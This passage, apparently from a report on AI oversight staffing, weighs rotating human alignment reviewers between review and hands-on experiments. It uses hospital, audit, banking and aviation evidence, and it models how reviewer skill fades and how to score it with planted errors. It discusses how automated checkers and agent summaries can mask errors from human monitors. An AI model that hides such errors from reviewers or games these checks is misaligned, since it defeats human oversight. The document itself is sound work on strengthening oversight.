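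Experienced doctors hand over patients too, and US hospitalists usually do so after working several consecutive days. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) compared patients admitted one or two days before a hospitalist's last working day with patients admitted six or seven days before it. Those admitted closer to the last day were 64% more likely to have had two hospitalists, but the groups were otherwise very similar. Across 597,288 hospital stays, 10.6% of patients in each group died within 30 days.

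Among the sickest quarter of patients, 27.8% of those who arrived near the end of the doctor's run died, compared with 26.8% of those who arrived earlier. An actual handover might do more harm than this, because the study only compared patients with a higher chance of a handover to patients with a lower chance. Farid and colleagues planned the subgroup analysis in advance but call it exploratory. The healthiest quarter did very slightly better when a handover was likely, which is hard to explain and is a reason for some caution about both results.

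If reviews follow the same pattern, a reviewer can safely hand over most of her queue, except for a few difficult cases. She could stop accepting difficult cases two weeks before her block of experiments and spend the time finishing the ones she has. If a case will obviously last for months, a second reviewer could follow it from the start.

A few days of confusion after a handover should do less harm on an alignment team than in a hospital, because a patient can deteriorate overnight while a report stays the same until somebody reads it. But a new doctor usually sees that a patient is getting worse, whereas nothing alerts a new reviewer to an error that her predecessor was about to find.

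### How long one person stays in charge

Shorter periods in charge mean more handovers. In a randomised trial published by Lucas and colleagues in 2012, attending physicians (the senior doctors who supervise residents) served for two or four weeks at a time. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to return to hospital unexpectedly. Doctors on two-week rotations were less burnt out, but residents and medical students rated them lower on their ability to evaluate trainees, according to *Association of 1‐ versus 2‐week faculty rotations for resident teaching services* (Levy, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

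The trainees' complaint is probably more relevant to alignment than the readmission figures. A doctor evaluating a trainee has to notice habits, such as sounding surer than the evidence allows, and a few cases may not reveal them. A reviewer judging how far to trust a particular kind of agent has a similar job. She could do it adequately in six months between blocks, but perhaps not in six weeks. However, the ratings are only opinions, and nobody checked whether the four-week doctors' evaluations were more accurate.

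Levy and colleagues compared one-week and two-week stints for doctors at a Michigan hospital. The median patient stay was 94 hours with one-week doctors and 95 hours with two-week doctors, and about 16% of patients in each group were readmitted within 14 days. Within 30 days of admission, 30 of 701 patients in the one-week group had died (4.3%), compared with 17 of 650 in the two-week group (2.6%). That gap could be chance, but the study can't rule out a real difference. The doctors also weren't randomly assigned, because nearly all who had expressed a preference got the length they wanted.

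The residents in that hospital usually stayed for four weeks, however long the attending physician stayed. They knew the patients, which may be why a weekly change of supervisor seemed to do so little harm. Two thirds of survey respondents preferred supervisors who stayed for two weeks, and some mentioned having less to explain.

### What a structured handover recovers

Part of the harm from a change of doctor may come from a bad handover. Manzoor and colleagues list common problems, including poor written notes, the lack of a structured spoken handover and vague explanations of earlier decisions. Even a doctor who writes a good note can answer only the questions they expect the next doctor to have.

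The best-known remedy is I-PASS, a programme that trains doctors to cover five points every time. An outgoing alignment reviewer could use the same points for the sycophancy experiment:

- **I**llness severity: how much depends on the result. Here, the company is considering the new training for its next model.
- **P**atient summary: what the experiment tested, what it found and which parts she has checked herself.
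- **A**ction list: what is still outstanding, such as a plot of answer lengths that she asked for on Thursday.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong and what to do about it. If a rerun shows the same large fall in flips, her successor should read the answers that have no final letter.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: her successor explains the case back to her, and she corrects him.

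She can record a suspicion in the contingency plan without having to prove it. Having her successor explain the case back is like a very short version of the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, and it would show at once if the successor had understood only the summary.

Nine children's hospitals in the US and Canada introduced I-PASS between 2011 and 2013, and researchers counted medical errors for six months before and six months after. Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 cases per 100. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, hardly longer than before.

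Every hospital adopted the programme, so there was no comparison group, and the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in. But harm that nobody could have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the hospitals weren't simply seeing healthier patients. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, while the fall in medication errors was small enough to be due to chance. Three of the nine hospitals didn't clearly improve.

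These results don't show what share of handover-related errors a structured handover prevents, because the 23% reduction is measured across all errors, including those unrelated to handovers. I-PASS would have prevented a little under half of the handover-related errors if they made up half of the original total, and nearly all of them if they made up a quarter.

A better handover document doesn't guarantee a better outcome. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers by surgical staff. Eighteen months after the training, eight of the nine elements they checked were notably better than before, but readmissions and reported complications had not changed significantly. Complications after surgery have many causes, so a small benefit would have been hard to detect.

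I-PASS also deals mainly with shift changes, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that its use by more experienced physicians still needs study. A doctor who goes home after a shift is usually back the next morning and can correct a misunderstanding, while a resident who moves to another service may not see the patient again. An alignment handover resembles both in some ways, since the reviewer is away for weeks but can still be reached. It might work better to have two conversations, one before she leaves and another a week later, when her successor has found out what he doesn't understand.

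### One at a time or all together

A team can replace its people gradually or all at once, and armies have tried both. In the Vietnam War, the US Army sent most soldiers for individual tours of a year, so units were always replacing people who knew the area with newcomers. Officers often commanded a unit for only about six months. Critics later blamed the policy for weak cohesion and repeated mistakes, though the draft and falling support for the war may have had similar effects that are hard to separate from those of the policy.

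Tank crews allow a narrower test, because a crew is small and the Army scores its shooting. In Kress, in *Validation of Tank Gunnery Training Tasks*,

 the amount of turnover in a crew had no relationship with its score on the Army's gunnery test. Crews did shoot better when the gunner had more experience in the job. That suggests that a competent newcomer can fit into a crew quickly, at least where everyone has drilled the same commands. Reviewers share far fewer fixed procedures, so a newcomer to their work probably loses more.

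In the 1980s the Army tried to keep soldiers together instead. Under a scheme called COHORT, a company trained and served as a group for about three years. But such a group also breaks up all at once, and its shared experience is lost.

As a compromise, the Toronto hospitals staggered their changeovers from July 2013. Residents and attending physicians had previously changed on the same Monday, but the attending physicians now changed on a Wednesday or Thursday, so that somebody on the team always knew the patients. The changeover lengthened stays by about 5% before the reform and about 2% afterwards. Manzoor and colleagues found that this difference could be due to chance, so the reform may have helped a little or not at all.

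Staggering rotation dates has almost no downside for an alignment team, so even a small benefit would justify it. But it doesn't help much if the only two people who know a difficult case leave in successive months. A manager would need to check who knows which cases before setting the order.

### A second look

A change of overseer can also improve the work. Amaral, Barros and colleagues (2014), in *Nighttime Cross-Coverage is Associated with Decreased ICU Mortality*, followed 629 admissions to intensive care at one teaching hospital. On some nights, the doctor on duty was covering for a colleague and knew the patients less well. Each day of exposure to a covering doctor was associated with 23% lower odds of death (95% confidence interval 1% to 40%), contrary to the dominant view in the field that such cover harms patients.

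Covering doctors made a decision on 19.3% of nights, compared with 10.4% for the others, and gave more painkillers and transfusions. Amaral and colleagues suggest that a second look may correct mistakes the usual doctor has stopped noticing, but making more decisions doesn't necessarily mean making better ones. The result also comes from one hospital and only just reaches significance, so it could easily disappear in a larger study.

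A team can get a second look at its work without rotating staff. In *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), doctors in six French emergency departments described their cases to a colleague three times a day and got feedback. Adverse events, which included near misses, affected 6.4% of patients during the cross-checking periods and 10.7% during ordinary care. This is much better evidence than the intensive care study, because the trial assigned the periods at random and the people counting the events didn't know which periods had cross-checking. Most of the improvement was in near misses, and the fall in serious preventable events could have been due to chance.

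Alignment reviewers could present two or three cases to each other every morning. This would bring new perspectives to their work with far less effort than a handover, which weakens the argument for rotating people for that purpose.

### Bad news that an incumbent keeps quiet

Cross-checking works less well if the person presenting the case would rather leave something out. Suppose a reviewer approved the sycophancy result in March and finds the cut-off answers in June. She would have to admit that she missed them if she reported them, and perhaps nobody will ever know if she says nothing.

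Bank loan officers face a similar choice when a borrower they have rated highly gets into trouble. In *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) studied a commercial bank that routinely reassigned its officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to move, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news about whether borrowers would repay. Hertzberg and colleagues think this is because admitting a problem damages an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

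The improvement therefore came from the departing officer, before the handover. The same could happen in an alignment team only if a reviewer knew well in advance when she would rotate out and expected her successor to check reports she had already approved, rather than only take over the unread ones.

Rotation can also make people careless. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, distinguish hard information, which managers can verify, from soft information, which they can't. If the information about a loan is soft and the loan goes bad after a change of officers, the bank can't tell which officer was at fault, so both have less reason to make an effort on loans that span the change. Bhowal and colleagues found evidence of this in loan records.

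Logs of alignment work can show who approved a report, when, and whether they opened the raw answers. But they can't show whether a careful reviewer would have thought to ask about answer lengths, so two reviewers who shared a case could each blame the other for not asking. A manager could reduce this problem by making the outgoing reviewer approve or reject every case she has nearly finished, and by recording which questions she has left open.

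The reason for leaving also seems to matter. At one bank, non-payment jumped among the clients of officers who had been fired, but there was no comparable change among the clients of officers who had resigned, mostly for jobs elsewhere. Some of the fired officers may have hidden bad loans, which their successors had good reason to expose. A reviewer who leaves at the end of a scheduled block keeps her job and has to work with her colleagues afterwards, so she should be more willing to give a frank handover.

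Short absences may be enough to expose some kinds of concealment. US bank regulators have long advised banks to make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks' leave in a row, because many frauds need daily attention to stay hidden. A six-week block away from oversight would help expose a reviewer who had been quietly closing alerts in the same way. It would do less to reveal a single bad approval from months ago, because the reviewer doesn't have to do anything further to hide it.

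### Limits measured in years

Other occupations use rotation mainly to stop overseers from becoming too loyal to the people they oversee. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the partner who leads the audit of a US public company has had to leave that role after five years and wait another five before returning. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and has traditionally moved them after at most seven years. Inspectors need time to learn a plant, so a much shorter limit would lose a lot of knowledge.

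Some evidence suggests that auditors behave like the loan officers. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang studied audits of Chinese companies and found that auditors required more corrections to the accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Corrections measure audit quality only indirectly, because nobody knows how many errors remained. But the pattern would make sense if departing partners didn't want their successors to find missed errors, and the successors had no earlier approvals to defend.

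These limits are about ten times as long as the six-month interval suggested for maintaining experimental skill. A team that rotates for skill would therefore change its overseers more often than independence requires, provided the overseers don't go straight back to the same work. An auditor who took six weeks off and then returned to the same client would defeat the purpose of the rule.

Continuity conflicts with independence. A reviewer who takes back her old queue can use what she remembers, but she also returns to the same colleagues and her own past approvals. The audit and nuclear rules suggest a reasonable compromise, in which she returns to the same area after most blocks and moves to a new one every few years. Few alignment teams have existed long enough to need a seven-year limit, and two years may be better in a field that changes this quickly.

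### Reviewing one's own experiments

Rotation also creates a conflict of interest that full-time reviewers never face. A reviewer produces her own results during her experiment block, and when she returns to the review queue, those results may still be there for her to review.

Under the international standards for internal auditors, who check their own employer's operations, an auditor is presumed not to be objective about an activity she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. The presumption covers honest people too, because someone who designed a process tends to find the same choices reasonable when she checks it.

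A narrow version of the rule would cause an alignment team very little trouble. The reviewer finishes one or two experiments in six weeks, and in the following six months she would review nearly 300 reports at her usual eleven a week. The team would only have to send the one or two reports on her own experiments to a colleague. The rule should also cover later experiments that reuse her dialogues or her counting program, because a fault she finds in one of those would also be a fault in her own work.

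A broad ban would do harm. If she spent her block on sycophancy and the team then barred her from reviewing any sycophancy research for a year, it would lose her judgement on the subject she had just learned most about. With blocks every six months, each new ban would also start before the last one had ended, and after a few blocks she might be allowed to review very little. The ban should cover particular results and code, and she should still be able to review other work on the topic.

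Favours between colleagues are harder to prevent. In a team of twelve that takes turns, one person reviews a colleague's experiment in March and the colleague reviews hers in September, so both have a reason to be lenient. The FDA's researcher-reviewers mostly avoid this problem because they judge applications from outside companies. Removing names from an alignment team's reports would probably not help much, because in a group of twelve, reviewers will usually guess whose experiment it is. The team could send experiments from hands-on blocks to reviewers in another team, or plant known errors in some of them and see whether colleagues report them.

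The person who ran an experiment still knows its weaknesses better than anyone. A reviewer who has returned from a block of experiments should answer questions about her results and volunteer any doubts she didn't have time to check, but someone else should decide whether to approve the results.

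## Working out a schedule and testing whether it preserves skill

A team that gives a quarter of its time to experiments can schedule it as one three-month block a year or as one month in every four. The team can compare the two schedules with simple arithmetic, but it needs an estimate of how fast skill fades, and nobody has measured that for alignment reviewers. It would have to test its own staff before it could trust the answer.

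### A model of one reviewer

Let skill be 1 for someone who has run experiments full-time for years, and 0 for someone who has never run one. Each month of oversight, a reviewer keeps a share q of her skill, with q set here to a hypothetical 0.95. A reviewer who starts at 1 therefore has 0.63 left after nine months and 0.54 after a year. During hands-on work, the gap between her skill and 1 shrinks at the same rate, 5% a month.

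If she keeps to one schedule for long enough, her skill settles into a regular cycle. Suppose each block lasts h months, each interval lasts m months, and she starts a block at her low point, L. The gap is then 1 − L, and the block shrinks it to q^h × (1 − L). Her peak, P, is therefore 1 − q^h × (1 − L). The interval takes her back down to L = q^m × P. Putting the second equation into the first gives

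P = (1 − q^h) / (1 − q^(h + m))

The table applies the formula to four schedules. The fifth column shows the results if the first half-month of each block teaches her nothing because she is still finding a question and learning the new tools. In that case, the numerator becomes 1 − q^(h − 0.5).

| Schedule | Time on experiments | Peak | Low | Low with a slow start | Role changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
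| Three months in twelve | 25% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2 |
| Two months in eight | 25% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 3 |
| One month in four | 25% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Six weeks after every six months | 19% | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.10 | About 3 |

Without the slow start, short blocks keep her skill from falling as low as it does with longer ones. They don't raise her average skill over the whole cycle, which in this model always equals the share of her time she spends on experiments. For a given share, the timetable only affects how far her skill rises above and falls below that average.

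The slow start reverses the ranking because it uses up half of a one-month block but only a sixth of a three-month one. The two block lengths break even when getting started takes about a week. The earlier estimate was one or two weeks, so longer blocks do better in the model. They also need fewer role changes, and something may be lost in the handover each time someone leaves the queue.

The six-week block suggested earlier as a minimum does badly here, partly because it provides less total practice. Extending it to two months while keeping the six-month interval brings the low point almost level with that of the nine-and-three schedule. The longer block looks like a better default for a team that can spare a quarter of its reviewing time.

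The table gives long-run figures, and the cycle takes years to settle. A reviewer who starts at a skill level of 1 and follows the nine-and-three schedule is at 0.43 after 21 months, just before her second block. Without rotation, she would be at 0.34. A team that expects to need human reviewers for only two years should give that difference more weight than the long-run figures.

### What the model leaves out

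In the model, a reviewer who never runs another experiment eventually loses all her skill, but real people keep some knowledge permanently. If half of her skill never fades and the other half follows the model, a low of 0.20 becomes 0.60. Reviewing may also maintain part of the skill, which would raise the low point similarly.

People also relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. If a returning reviewer closes 30% of the gap each month instead of 5%, the low points rise to 0.53 for three months in twelve and 0.64 for one month in four. With the slow start, they are 0.50 and 0.47, so the longer block is only slightly better.

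The model may therefore greatly underestimate reviewers' skill. A low of 0.20 doesn't mean that a reviewer catches a fifth of the errors she used to. The comparison between schedules is a little more reliable, but it depends on the start-up time, which a team could measure by recording how many days each reviewer takes to get an experiment working.

### From one reviewer to a team

If twelve people follow the nine-and-three schedule and start a month apart, nine are always on the queue. In the model, the one who has just returned is at 0.31, the one with a month left is at 0.21, and the nine average about 0.25 all year. If everyone left at the same time, nobody would review for three months, and then the whole team would decline together. Staggering also lets a manager send the strangest reports to whoever came back most recently.

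A team may need more skill than usual if its automated checker fails. It can start extra training then, but the training takes time to help. Gan and Gan work out how much skill the team must already have. In their example, 10% of it fades each period and new training first helps four periods after the failure. The team has to get through the current period and the next three with what it has. If it starts with exactly the skill it needs, counted as 1, it falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left in the last of those periods, it must start with

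1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

or 37% more than it needs. The general rule is to divide the need by the survival rate once for every period of the training lag except the first.

An alignment team that loses 5% a month and can get people through a block by the third month needs a reserve of 11%. If it has to train recent hires for a year before they are useful, it needs a reserve of 76%. Gan and Gan showed with a model of incentives that an organisation with a good checker has little incentive to pay for either reserve.

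A team needs a smaller reserve of skill if training is already under way. In the first example, if training adds 0.1 to the team's skill every period, it exactly replaces what fades, and the team can start at 1. A staggered rotation can replace skill in this way because somebody is always due back from a block. This stops working if the manager responds to the broken checker by cancelling everyone's next block.

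### Scoring reviewers on planted errors

A team can measure its reviewers' skill by planting errors in reports, provided it has verified the rest of each one. For AI research, Gan and Gan suggest planting errors such as a wrong sign, an unsuitable statistical test, or test data that has leaked into the training data.

The team has to include clean reports too, since a reviewer who rejects everything will find every error. It then combines two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty reports that she rejects for the right reason, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean reports that she wrongly rejects. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

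d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 faulty reports and 100 clean ones, catching 50 of the errors and wrongly rejecting 5 clean reports. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, her d′ is 1.645. After a block of experiments, she catches 70 errors but wrongly rejects 20 clean reports, so her d′ is now 0.524 + 0.842, or 1.37. Taken at face value, the block made her more suspicious but no better at telling faulty reports from clean ones.

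The schedule model can also use this index to measure skill. Gan and Gan square d′ and subtract the squared d′ of people without the relevant training, which is 0.25 in their illustration. The reviewer's first result squares to 2.71, so her skill is 2.46. To catch 90% of errors with the same false-alarm rate, she would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times as much.

A team should repeat the test with the automated checker switched on. If the reviewer then catches 91% of errors, her squared score rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. The team can also score the checker alone on the same reports. If its squared score is 10 but it adds only 6.25 to hers, she may be ignoring good warnings or deferring to it when she should object, or the two may be detecting the same things. If the checker's own score falls on new work, it is no longer working well, even if it still runs and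 produces charts as usual.

### Why small losses don't show up

A test with 200 reports would take a reviewer five weeks at an hour per report, and it would measure d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. In Gan and Gan's illustration, one period without practice reduces a skill of 2.46 by 15%, which lowers d′ from 1.645 to 1.53 and the hit rate from 50% to 45%. The difference between two 200-report tests has a standard error of about 0.35, three times that drop in d′.

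Each test would need roughly 7,000 faulty reports and 7,000 clean ones to detect that loss four times out of five. Nine reviewers who each read eleven reports a week would need more than two and a half years to finish one test. With 100 reports of each kind, the team could reliably detect only a very large drop in the hit rate, from 50% to about 16%.

Adding clean reports helps more than adding faulty ones, because a low false-alarm rate is hard to measure precisely. With 400 clean reports and 100 faulty ones, the standard error falls to 0.16. The team could save time by planting errors in the ordinary queue, where the clean reports need reviewing anyway. But somebody would have to confirm that the reports assumed to be clean are clean, and remove the planted errors before anyone relied on the results.

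The smaller test is much better at checking whether a reviewer meets a fixed standard. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer who catches half of the errors scores 1.645 and one who catches 90% scores 2.93, a gap of about five times the standard error. A team could therefore test reviewers against a standard each year and accept that it won't detect small changes between tests.

Estimating how fast skill fades would require combining results from many people over longer periods. The obvious method is to measure how well each person's earlier score predicts the later one, after allowing for practice in between. Random error in the earlier score weakens that link, which makes forgetting look faster than it is. Gan and Gan address this by splitting each test in half and using one half to correct for the noise in the other.

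### Writing errors that are hard enough to find

Recent tests of AI reviewers show that the results depend heavily on which errors the testers plant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first attempt was useless because the models found the errors too easily. Litvak made harder errors by deleting information, such as the sentence that explained how the main outcome was calculated.

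The best single system found 71 of the final 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. For one of these, Litvak removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. The sycophancy report similarly omits the fact that some answers were cut off. A test made up only of wrong numbers would give little evidence of whether reviewers could catch that omission.

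Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that found more errors generally made more comments. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An alignment team could reduce that problem by collecting mistakes it discovered late in its own work and planting similar ones in new reports.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Most systems found blatant errors more often than subtle ones. Detection rates also varied by type of error. The coding agent Claude Code, reviewing in free form, caught 9% of one type and 44% of another. A reviewer's score could therefore rise between two tests just because the second contained easier errors. The team should write both sets of errors in advance and randomly choose which set each reviewer gets first.

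Current AI reviewers should also check the same reports. If together they catch nearly all of the planted errors, as Litvak's systems did, the human skill worth preserving is finding the errors they miss.

### Comprehension audits

A planted error tests whether someone finds a fault that the testers already know about. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 test whether someone understands the work, whether or not it contains a fault.

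The auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment and its conclusions, and study it. They then question the people responsible at short notice, for perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may not use AI to answer the questions, but they may use it to find and display their work. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must hold back anything that depends on the work until its staff have corrected the shortcomings the auditors found.

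An auditor of the sycophancy experiment could ask what the counting program does with an answer that has no final letter. A researcher who had read only the agent's summary wouldn't know, and the question might expose the error before anyone suspected it, which a planted-error test can't do.

However, the audits would be a poor measure of whether rotation preserves an individual's skill. The people responsible pass as a group if at least one of them can answer each important question, so one recent experimenter could get the group through even if several colleagues no longer knew the answers. The proposal also requires deep understanding of how the team designed and built an experiment, but only good familiarity with its findings and analysis. It explicitly doesn't count errors of scientific judgement as failures, so someone could explain the program perfectly, wrongly conclude that the cut-off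 answers didn't matter, and still pass.

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding. If a tenth of a company's work would fail an audit, 22 randomly chosen audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. But auditors would need about 200 audits before and 200 after to show reliably that the failure rate had doubled from 10% to 20%.

The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about three months, roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. At that pace, 400 audits would take about four years. A team could still run a few audits each year to warn of declining skill, and plant errors to measure how well individual reviewers perform.

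### Keeping a record of practice

A team can't estimate how hands-on work affects its reviewers unless it knows how much of that work they actually did, and the timetable shows only what the manager planned.

In 2013, the FAA encouraged more flying by hand. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the agency still couldn't tell how often pilots did it. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported that figure.

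The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely if ever flew. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots had to practise flying by hand.

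Asking the pilots how much they practised wouldn't have shown whether they had kept their skills. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their combined scores on manual manoeuvres were still below the FAA's standard. They may have overstated how much they practised, or practised the wrong things.

The FAA still prefers encouraging practice to setting quotas. Its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines not to require a fixed amount of practice, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports it, and its *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the advice. This is reasonable, because a badly chosen quota can waste time or encourage practice in unsuitable conditions. But getting evidence for a good quota requires recording how much pilots practise and testing them afterwards.

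Alignment teams can track hands-on work more easily, since agents already log most of what they do. For each block, a team could record when the reviewer got her first experiment working, who designed the controls, whether she wrote down a diagnosis before asking an agent, and how many results she explained. Counting her days away from the review queue would be a poor substitute, because she might have spent them supervising agents.

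Records can also discourage practice. The aviation training publisher Halldale reported on an airline survey in *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that automatic monitoring will flag their deviations. A reviewer whose manager counts failed experiments would similarly choose experiments that are likely to succeed, and would learn less. The team should keep practice records out of performance reviews, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend for audit results.

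### Randomising the start dates

A team that compares reviewers who volunteered for a block with those who stayed on the queue may only learn that keen people are better reviewers. If it instead compares everyone before and after the block, it may mistake the effect of a new AI model for the effect of the block.

A stepped-wedge trial avoids both problems. Everyone eventually receives the treatment, but the researchers randomise when each person starts. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, note that it suits cases where an organisation can't treat everyone at once. Rotation is such a case because somebody has to stay on the queue. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, researchers can't ethically justify delaying a treatment they already know works just to measure its effect, but they can justify the design if the start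 has to be phased anyway.

Gan and Gan propose such a trial for the arrival of a new checking tool. A similar trial of rotation could work as follows:

1. Test all twelve reviewers on planted errors before anyone leaves the queue.
2. Pair reviewers with similar experience, and decide at random which of each pair starts in the first half of the year. Then draw the exact months. With so few people, a simple draw could put most of the veterans first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, recommend matching or grouping for this reason.
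3. Start one three-month block each month.
4. After seven months, give the same test to the five who have returned and the five who are still waiting. Both groups will have lived through the same changes in AI tools.
5. Keep testing the returners, to see how long any benefit lasts.

The people who score the tests shouldn't know who has had a block. The reviewers will know, and those about to rotate out may behave differently, as the loan officers did before they changed clients. The standard analysis assumes that people don't react in advance, so the team should tell reviewers their dates as late as it reasonably can.

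A trial with one team is probably too small to reliably detect even the improvement needed to make up for the lost reviewing time, from 45% of errors to 60% in the earlier example. Suppose each of the ten people reads 50 faulty reports, and reviewers' true hit rates typically differ by 10 percentage points. A real improvement of 15 points would then be about twice the standard error, so the trial would miss it roughly half the time. The baseline test would help somewhat. Pooling results from four teams running the same trial would halve the standard error, which is a good reason for AI companies to do so.

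Even very large trials of this kind can be inconclusive. Chicago's police department randomly assigned 5,537 officers to one of 72 months for training in how to treat the public fairly, according to *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions* (2026). The original study reported large falls in complaints and in the use of force. Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error in the study and helped the original researchers correct it, as they describe in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021). The corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints, but it couldn't rule out a fall of up to a third.

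Roth and Sant'Anna then developed a more precise method for trials with random start dates. It weights each person's earlier results by how well they predict later ones, whereas the usual methods fix the weight in advance. With the same data, it ruled out any fall in complaints larger than 13%. An alignment team could use the method too, and should publish its data so that others can find its mistakes.

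The method treats training as permanent, but the benefit of a block may fade. Roth and Sant'Anna note that in such cases the method measures the effect of having started on a particular date. That estimate is still useful if the team reports the results separately for reviewers who came back one, three and six months ago.

A trial could also compare rotation with a shorter form of training. Gan and Gan suggest randomising a training programme separately. An alignment team could give a random half of its reviewers the two-day exercise built around a broken experiment before any of them starts a block. If those reviewers then find as many unfamiliar errors as colleagues who have spent three months on experiments, the team can keep the exercise and cancel the remaining blocks.
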